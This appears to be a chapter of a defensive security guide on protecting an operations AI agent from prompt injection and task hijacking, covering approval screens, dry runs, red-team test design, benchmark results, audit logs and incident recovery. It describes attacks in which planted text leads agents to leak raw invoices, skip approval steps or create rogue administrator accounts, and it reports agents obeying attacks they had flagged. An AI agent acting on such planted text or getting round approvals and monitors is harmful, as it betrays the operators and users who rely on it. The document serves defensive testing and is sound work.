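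Confidence is a poor guide to whether someone has checked properly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made silent errors. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed these errors. Some ran general checks that could not have revealed the fault, and others misread evidence of it.

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that the agents often force users to choose between frequent permission prompts and a reviewing model that offers little transparency or control.

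### What the approver needs to see

Some harmful actions look innocent even to a careful reader. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the reviewer can see the problem only by comparing the file's contents with the original instruction.

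The researchers gave 80 people 12 decisions each, half of them harmful, and varied the information on the approval screen.

| Information shown | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Description and exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The above, the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
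| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing people the facts. Adding a sentence that stated the effect, such as "the attachment was built from raw invoices", may have helped further, but with 20 people in each group, the adjusted difference between the last two rows could be anything from a 20-point improvement to a 4-point worsening. The sentence didn't help at all when the harm depended on a chain of several steps. The participants also knew less about the work than a company's own engineers would, and they saw far more attacks than real reviewers do.

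For the log clean-up, the company could let an engineer decide about the second deletion instead of blocking it outright. The agent's summary might say that it wants to delete old logs because the disk is nearly full. That is true as far as it goes, and most engineers would approve it. An approval screen built from the program's own records would show the following:

- The exact command, which deletes every log more than seven days old.
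- The target, which is the reports log folder on host A.
- The origin of the task, which is a staff ticket, and of the seven-day limit, which first appeared in text from a website visitor.
- The effect, which is the loss of about three weeks of logs that the company's policy says to keep.

The third item would probably stop most engineers, and the agent might have left it out because it had accepted the visitor's warning about the disk as fact. Once the engineer approves a command, the program must run exactly that command, and ask again if any part of it changes. The screen should also mark any missing information as missing. For example, if the program can't determine where the seven-day limit came from, the screen should list the source as unknown rather than omit the line.

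The summary of the effect also needs links to the underlying records. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could mislead reviewers as the agent's account does, and they did not test whether people would notice the error.

### Which actions deserve a person

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) found that asking a person to approve the most severe actions, as is usually advised, added nothing in a system with strict fixed rules. The rules had already blocked every action severe enough to trigger an approval request. The remaining harm came from permitted actions with bad contents, such as a false report or an email containing a fraudulent link.

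Asking for approval when untrusted data had influenced an action worked better. Average harm fell from 0.69 to about 0.2 on a ten-point scale. The agent made between 0.38 and 0.56 approval requests per innocent task, depending on the settings. Even at the lower rate, an agent that handles 10,000 tasks a month would make 3,800 requests. Harm rose again when the researchers modelled tired reviewers or a flood of requests.

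A company could limit the number of approval requests by requiring approval only for actions that are both hard to undo and possibly influenced by an outsider's text, plus a few actions whatever their origin, such as creating administrator accounts or paying a new supplier. The agent could take reversible actions without asking, and fixed rules would block anything that no engineer should approve. People also seem to judge plans more carefully than single commands, so one approval for a night's maintenance may be a better safeguard than thirty separate ones, provided the program holds the agent to the approved plan.

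The program has to enforce the request for approval. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) studies skills, which are files of instructions for a particular kind of work. If an approval step exists only as an instruction, a skill can remove it by instructing the agent not to ask. Chrome has both enforced steps and steps that depend on instructions. It requires confirmation before the agent opens any site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks, while for purchases and messages Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause". The list is more dependable, but it covers only the sites that someone has added to it.

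### Dry runs, delays and undoing

A command is easier to judge once its effects are known. The same build command might delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file that the command doesn't mention. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Caper, a system that tries each command before deciding whether to allow it. Caper saves the state of the agent's isolated workspace, runs the command there with the network off and records the changes. A second model then compares a short report of the effects with the user's task. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved state and tells the agent why the command was rejected.

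The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote files. Each was paired with a harmless task that had the same request and command. The judging model blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks when given only the conversation and 1.0% when also given the command's effects. Harm fell from 17.6% to 7.8% of the dangerous tasks. Asking the model to predict the effects reduced harm at least as well but did not reduce the false blocks, because the model remained unsure about its prediction.

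Harm remained in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks with Claude Code's own classifier, and in 6.9% when Caper replaced it. The median decision took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the dry run. Flowsh, described earlier, also holds back a command's effects, but it applies fixed rules to them, while Caper's model can assess whether the user would have wanted them.

A dry run can't undo or reveal every effect of an action. Restoring a workspace does not recall an email that was sent. A trial restart on a copy of a server would show little of the real damage, because the copy has no customers to disconnect. A program can also behave differently on a later run. Wu and colleagues did not test Caper against attackers who knew about it.

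Reversible actions help if somebody notices the mistake. The agent can move files to a holding folder instead of deleting them, or disable an account instead of removing it. The agent should not decide for itself whether its action needs undoing. In one system that Wu and colleagues tested, the agent saw a summary of its changes and could reverse them. It reversed nothing in 36 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and 33 of those 36 ended in harm.

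A delay gives people time to cancel an action that can't be reversed. The company could hold payments to new accounts until the next morning and notify the person responsible through a channel that the agent doesn't control. A delay that starts at 02:00 doesn't help if it ends while everyone who could object is still asleep. Delays also suit payments better than repairs, because a server that is down needs fixing right away. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how many harmful agent actions such delays stop.

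### Judgement behind fixed rules

A checker becomes less effective when attackers adapt to it. One such strategy reduced the share of multi-step violations that Hossain and colleagues' monitor caught from 86% to 75%. Someone who favours fixed rules could reasonably ask why a company should use a checker whose error rate depends on how hard the attacker tries.

Rules and a checker, whether a second model or a person, deal with different harms. A rule can restrict an agent to sending reports to the finance department, but it can't ensure that the reports are true. If the checker misses a false report, the rule still limits the damage to a false report sent to a permitted recipient. Without rules, a checker's mistake could allow any harm that the agent's account can do. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, judgement reduced the harm that remained under strict rules, which more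 rules of the same kind could not do.

Layers of review protect less than their separate error rates suggest, because they often miss the same things. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. People caught six of those, but would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's. A second judge is more useful when it has different information from the first, such as the result of a dry run or a phone call to the employee who supposedly filed the ticket.

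The second model should be able to refuse an action that the rules allow, but not to permit one they forbid. Otherwise, an attacker who persuades that model also gets past the rules.

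## Testing the defences and responding when they fail

A company that signs its tasks, restricts its agent's commands and has a second model review them may still not know how well these defences work together. Two layers may leave a gap between them, as GitHub's did in Guan's tests, or an engineer may have switched one off during an upgrade and forgotten about it. The company has to test the defences by attacking a copy of the agent and counting how many attacks succeed. Some real attacks may get through even if the test goes well, so the company also needs records that reveal them and a rehearsed way to stop them.

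### A test in six steps

These steps suit an agent that takes work from a queue, such as the invented company's operations agent.

1. Build an isolated copy of the agent. Give it the same model, program, tools, rules and intake routes as the original, but dummy credentials that work only on test servers. Replace email and payment services with stand-ins that record what the agent sends and deliver nothing. The dummy credentials need the same permissions as the real ones, because a copy that can't create administrator accounts will never create one for an attacker.
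2. Run legitimate maintenance tasks with no attack, such as restarts, log clean-ups and password resets copied from old tickets. The results provide a baseline and reveal how often the defences stop honest work.
3. Attack every intake route in the inventory. Depending on the route, the tester adds a task, alters an approved one, or plants hostile text in something the agent will read during a genuine job.
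4. Before each run, define the harmful outcome as a change that a program can look for, such as a new administrator account or a permission that outlasts its task.
5. Run each case many times, because a model can respond differently to the same input.
6. Repeat the whole set after any change to the model, the tools, the standing instructions or the permissions.

A faulty test case can make an agent look safer or more dangerous than it is. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that generates attacks on always-on agents such as OpenClaw, and each case must pass four checks before it is used. The case must specify an outcome that a program can check. The agent must be likely to encounter the hostile text while doing the legitimate task, because it would probably never read text in a file it has no reason to open. The harmful outcome must not already be true at the start.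 For example, if the attack is meant to delete a file that is already missing, an agent that ignores the attack will appear to have carried it out. Finally, a trial agent must actually carry out the attack. Without this check, a tester may record a pass when the attack could never have worked on the test copy.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a program to check the outcome, because an attack could mislead a grading model as well as the agent. The tester should also send harmful tool calls straight to the code that checks them, as Muruaga did, so that the rules are tested even if the model refuses to make those calls.

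### Separate tests for each route

Test results for one attack route can be a poor guide to another. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on AgentDojo's tasks, putting identical hostile text either in a tool's output or in the tool description that the program gives the model beforehand. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through the output and 74.6% through the description. GPT-4.1 showed the opposite pattern, with 54.9% succeeding through the output and 6.8% through the description.

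Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 changed order when the text moved, so a company that chose the safer model on one route could have chosen the less safe one for another. Most models differed much less than these two. Testing only tool outputs understated the worse of the two rates by a median of 1.4 percentage points, but an owner can't know in advance whether its model is an exception.

Sakib and colleagues also found that two defences, repeating the user's instruction and marking outside text as data, greatly reduced attacks through outputs, but agents remained much more exposed to attacks through descriptions. A filter that took the descriptions into account reduced both kinds of attack.

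### Authorisation tests from the CSA guide

In the Cloud Security Alliance's red-teaming guide, Huang divides the tests for authorisation and control hijacking into seven groups. The table below adapts one test from each group to the operations agent, whose signed task allows it to restart three servers between 02:00 and 03:00.

| Group in the guide | Test on the operations agent | Result that passes |
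|---|---|---|
| Direct control hijacking | Submit a task with a forged issuer | The program refuses it before the model reads it |
| Permission escalation | Change the expiry time in the queue, then try a restart at 03:20 | The program refuses the task, and the server rejects the credential |
| Role inheritance | Give the agent two temporary roles in succession, then try an action that needs the first | The first role has ended |
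| Activity monitoring | Make repeated requests for extra permissions, then run one inconspicuous unauthorised task | Staff receive an alert for each |
| Separation of control and execution | Start a sensitive operation from the control panel without approval | Nothing runs |
| Audit trail | Alter an entry in the agent's log | The system flags the change |
| Least privilege | After the task, try everything its credential once allowed | Every attempt fails |

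Most of these rows test ordinary code. Code that checks a signature or an expiry time should give the right answer every time, so even one failure is a fault to repair. With a model, testers can only estimate how often it makes mistakes.

Huang sets no pass mark or number of trials for these tests, and warns that some methods in the guide are emerging practices rather than established standards. The guide also leaves repairs and the ranking of risks to other documents. The company therefore has to decide before testing which failures would keep the agent out of service. Any agent that can obtain administrator rights should probably be kept out of service if it fails the permission-escalation test.

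### Four measurements

Suppose the company prepares 30 attack cases, each combining hostile material with a legitimate task, and runs each case 20 times. It also runs 300 legitimate tasks without an attack and holds five drills in which staff must stop a misbehaving copy of the agent.

| Measurement | Definition | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of attack runs that end in the defined harm | 12 of 600, or 2.0% |
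| Task completion under attack | Share of attack runs in which the agent finishes the legitimate task and causes no harm | 498 of 600, or 83% |
| False-block rate | Share of legitimate tasks in which a defence stops a legitimate action | 9 of 300, or 3.0% |
| Time to containment | Time from the first harmful action until the agent can take no more | Median of 14 minutes |

The 2.0% success rate is less reassuring if all 12 successes came from one case. That attack would then work 60% of the time, and an attacker who found it would not need the other 29. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 post from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives a real example. Attacks with five goals succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the goals ranged from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program. The average concealed that attacks aimed at running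 the program had both a high success rate and severe consequences. The company should report the success rate for each case separately.

Researchers count completed tasks in two ways. Debenedetti and colleagues count a task as completed under attack only if the agent finishes it without the side effects the attacker wanted. Li and colleagues score the task and the attack separately, so an agent that restarts a server and also creates an account for the attacker has still completed its task. A buyer comparing two products needs to know which definition each vendor used.

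To measure false blocks fairly, testers need harmless cases that resemble the attacks. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, paired each of 38,675 web pages containing an attack with a copy without the attack. When they asked models to spot attacks in a sample of these pages, GPT-6 Astra wrongly flagged about 14% to 15% of the clean copies. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged about 4% to 5% but missed more attacks.

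A model may also recognise an attack and still follow it. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an attack, the same model had flagged that page when asked only to classify it. Testers should therefore measure the agent's actions, even if the vendor supplies good detection figures.

*Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)*, an online summary of Huang's guide, lists time to containment and the number of undetected harmful actions among its suggested measurements. A report needs both because an undetected attack has no containment time, and leaving it out makes the median look better. Containment time should run until the agent's credentials stop working, rather than until someone opens the alert, because the agent can keep acting in between. At one tool call every ten seconds, it can make 84 calls in 14 minutes.

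### A good score on known attacks

Many published results come from AgentDojo, so a buyer should know what it measures. It simulates an office with email and files, the chat service Slack, a travel agency and an online bank. The first version has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 goals for an attacker, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Within each setting, it combines every task with every goal:

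(40 × 6) + (21 × 5) + (20 × 7) + (16 × 9) = 629 security cases

Each case puts hostile text where an outsider could plausibly have written it. A program then checks the simulated accounts to see whether the attack worked. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports more than 900 current combinations. All the cases test indirect prompt injection, and the user's request is always honest, so a perfect score is no evidence that an agent would reject a forged or altered task.

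Debenedetti and colleagues warned that a fixed set of attacks would be of limited use, because developers can easily build a defence that stops only those attacks. CAISI confirmed the danger with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on a sample of AgentDojo's office tasks and tried them on tasks they had held back, where the strongest succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings, which suggests that an attacker may not need detailed knowledge of the target's system.

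That model is long out of date, but later models show a similar gap. In November 2026, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues reported results for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. The rows below come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the models.

| Source | Model | Known attacks that succeeded | New or adapted attacks that succeeded |
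|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 81% |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | At most 1% | 64.7% |
| Li and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | At most 1% | 62.0% |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% within 64 attempts |
| Chen and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% within 64 attempts |
| Kurakin and colleagues | Gemini 4 Argon | Under 1% for recent Gemini models | 34% within 320 attempts |

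In the AutoRedClaw cases with high rates, an attack counted as successful if outside text led the agent to save a harmful instruction in its long-term files or install a malicious skill, whether or not the agent later acted on it. The researchers also kept only cases that had already worked on a trial agent, so the rates, like DTap's, describe attacks chosen for their success.

The more useful finding for an owner is that the rate varied widely with the program around the model. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 62.0% in OpenClaw, 26.7% in Claude Code and 6.0% in SeClaw, a security-focused program. But SeClaw completed only 50% of the legitimate tasks, compared with 76% for OpenClaw. A company that changes the program needs to repeat its tests, even if it keeps the same model.

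The attacks in BrowseSafe++ came mostly from real websites. After an attack failed, a second model used the agent's response to revise the text. Some attacks only tried to change the agent's answer. For those that tried to make the agent change something else, such as a file or a message, the success rate fell to 7.9% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 28.5% for GPT-5.5. These figures are more relevant to an operations agent, but they are still too high for one with administrator rights.

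Kurakin and colleagues used 16 attacking agents, which worked in pairs, shared notes and built on one another's best attempts. Each attack tried to trigger a random tool call that was unrelated to the user's request and often harmless. The researchers had switched off Google's defences outside the model. The 34% therefore measures how well the model ignores stray instructions, and a complete product should do better against harmful ones.

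The attacker's strength made a large difference. Over 150 attempts, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in at least 96% of scenarios when any of six weaker models ran the attack, but in only 87% when Argon ran it. A company that tests with a weak attacking model could score almost perfectly and learn little about how its defences would hold up against a stronger one.

### The effect of repetition

If each attack attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

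P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 1% success rate and 100 attempts, this gives 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 300 attempts it gives about 95%.

The same formula limits what testers can conclude when no attack succeeds. If the true success rate is 3%, 100 test attempts will all fail about 5% of the time, so 100 failures can't comfortably rule out that rate. A real attacker who made 100 attempts at that rate would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. As a rule of thumb, ruling out a rate of p with 95% confidence takes about 3/p attempts without a success, or 3,000 for a rate of 0.1%.

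The formula overestimates the risk when some attacks nearly always work and others nearly always fail. When CAISI made 25 attempts at each of its five goals, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, but the formula would predict almost 100% from the 57% average. Some goals must have stayed difficult despite repeated attempts, so the formula should use the rate for a single case, not an average over several.

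An estimate that assumes every attempt has the same chance of success will understate the risk when attackers learn from their failures. In the Gemini 4 Argon test, attacks had succeeded in 13% of scenarios after 150 attempts and 34% after 320. If every attempt in every scenario had the same chance of success, the 13% would have grown to only about 26%. The attackers' shared notes probably account for much of the difference, although with 100 scenarios some of it could be chance.

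The defender can also limit the number of attempts. If an alert closes an intake route after ten suspicious tickets, an attacker with a 1% chance of success per ticket has a total chance of about 10%, unless they can come back under another name.

### Records that connect a command to its task

A server's log normally records that a service account ran a command, but not who asked the agent to run it, so the agent's program has to keep its own record of every tool call.

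| Fields | What investigators can find out |
|---|---|
| Task number, and a fingerprint of the task as the program accepted it | Which request authorised the command, and whether anyone edited it later |
| Issuer, person responsible and intake route | Who asked, and how the request arrived |
| Number of the parent task, and the agent that passed it on | Where delegated work began |
| Credential number, permissions, start and expiry | What authority the agent used, and what to revoke |
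| Exact command, target and time | Whether the server's log agrees |
| Decision of each check, and the name of any approver | Which defence failed |
| Result, including any files or accounts created | What someone has to reverse |
| Versions of the model, tools, rules and stored plan | Whether something changed shortly before the attack |

The fingerprint is a short value calculated from the task's contents, so it changes if anyone edits them. The log should contain the credential's number but never the credential itself, because agents and support staff read logs.

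The program should write these entries without relying on the model's account of its work. It should send them to a separate server where the agent's credentials permit adding entries but not changing or deleting them.

With these records, a program can compare the tasks that the issuer signed, the commands that the agent sent and the commands that the servers ran. Several mismatches deserve an immediate alert:

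- A privileged command has no matching task, or its target is missing from the task.
- A permission window is longer than the issuer's copy allows, or a credential still works after its task has closed.
- A server has run a command under the agent's account that the agent's log does not contain, perhaps because someone has stolen the key.
- Two accepted tasks have the same one-use number.
- A scheduled job, stored plan or instruction file has changed, and no task explains the change.
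- One sender or route produces a series of refused commands, as it might if someone were looking for wording that works.

The first five should raise far fewer false alarms than a model that looks for suspicious wording, because they rely on exact comparisons. They will still raise some if engineers use the agent's account by hand during emergencies, which is another reason to give people and agents separate accounts.

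These comparisons can't catch a valid task filed from an engineer's stolen account. For this case, Huang recommends testing whether the system detects departures from the agent's usual behaviour, such as repeated access to sensitive files. These alerts are less exact, so staff will have to dismiss more false alarms.

### Stopping the agent

Suppose an alert at 02:47 reports a new administrator account on payroll-1. The operations agent's service account created it, and no task mentions it.

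The engineer on duty first pauses the intake of tasks from every source, including schedules and messages from other agents. New tasks wait in the queue, where investigators can examine them later. The pause prevents more hostile tasks from starting but may not stop one that is already running.

The engineer then revokes the agent's credentials and ends its open sessions. The engineer has to remove the new administrator account at the same time, or the attacker can use it to continue without the agent. Any credentials that the agent passed to other agents or could have read also need replacing.

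*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) puts revoking credentials first, together with blocking outside network access and automatic forwarding. These measures work even when nobody yet knows how the attacker got in. Whether to revoke credentials before pausing intake hardly matters if one prepared command does both within seconds, but if the engineer has to do each by hand while the agent is still issuing commands, it's probably better to revoke first.

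The agent's work stops during all this, including work that people need. In joint guidance on adopting agents published in May, CISA (2026) and five partner agencies recommend "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", as quoted by the AI company TinyFish. For the invented company, that means accepting a night of missed maintenance and having engineers who can still restart a server themselves.

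### Tracing and reversing the damage

Before repairing anything, the team copies the logs, the queue, the agent's memory and its instruction files to a place the agent can't access. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends isolating harmful material and recording where it came from before deleting it, so the repair doesn't destroy the evidence.

The team then traces the agent's actions by task. In this example, the log links the new account to a genuine restart of reports-1. The model had read a stored plan containing an extra step, and nobody had turned the check on targets back on after an upgrade. The plan's history shows that the agent saved the extra step two days earlier while handling a staff ticket. Five other tasks have used the plan since then, so the team has to examine those too.

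The team can easily reverse some actions, for example by deleting an account or restoring a configuration file from a backup. Others need a new action that offsets the first, such as asking for a payment back, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the offsetting action can itself fail. If nobody knows whether a command took effect, the team should check the service's records before repeating it, because running it twice can duplicate the action. If an email revealed confidential data, the team has to tell the people affected.

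Restoring a backup can also cause new harm. The restored agent may repeat an old request in slightly different words, which the server treats as new, or regain a permission that someone had since withdrawn. If the invented company restored its record of one-use numbers from the previous day's backup, the program could accept unexpired tasks a second time. The credentials should therefore stay revoked until the restoration is complete.

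An agent could do some of this work itself. In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) had agents check for signs of harm after each step. When an agent found one, it followed a written repair procedure, abandoned the original task and created a rule to prevent a repeat. Across three types of agent, detection succeeded more than 90% of the time, and repair and prevention more than 95%.

Letting an agent repair the harm it caused looks useful after accidents, such as copying a sensitive file to an open folder. After an attack, a person or a separate program should make the repairs instead, because the attacker may have misled the agent, and the agent would need working credentials to do the work. Developers can measure how well agents make such repairs with BackBench, a set of 50 scenarios from *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) that includes recovering files and removing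 malicious programs.

### Restarting without repeating the attack

Replacing the credentials and restarting the agent at this point would be a mistake, because the altered plan is still in its memory. The agent could read the plan when it restarts and use its new key to create another administrator account.

The team first compares every waiting task with the issuer's signed copy and removes any that don't match. It then replaces the stored plans, memory, schedules and instruction files with copies from before the attack. It also has to look for anything derived from the harmful text, such as a summary the agent wrote or a note it sent to another agent. If the team can't tell whether a saved note is safe, deleting it usually does less harm than keeping it.

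Next, the team fixes the route that let the attacker in and restores the check on targets. It runs the same attack against the isolated copy, which should now refuse it, and adds the case to the permanent test set. A few variations are also worth trying, because a fix that blocks one wording may miss another.

The agent then gets its permissions back in stages. It might be allowed only to read server status on the first day, then to restart test servers, and later to restart billing-1. Tasks that waited in the queue go through every check again, and the program rejects any that have expired.

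Huang also recommends simulating a compromise and testing whether the agent recovers without reinfection. The company can rehearse this on the isolated copy with the people who would be on duty. A drill held at 11:00 with the security team already in the room will probably underestimate how long containment would take at 02:47.
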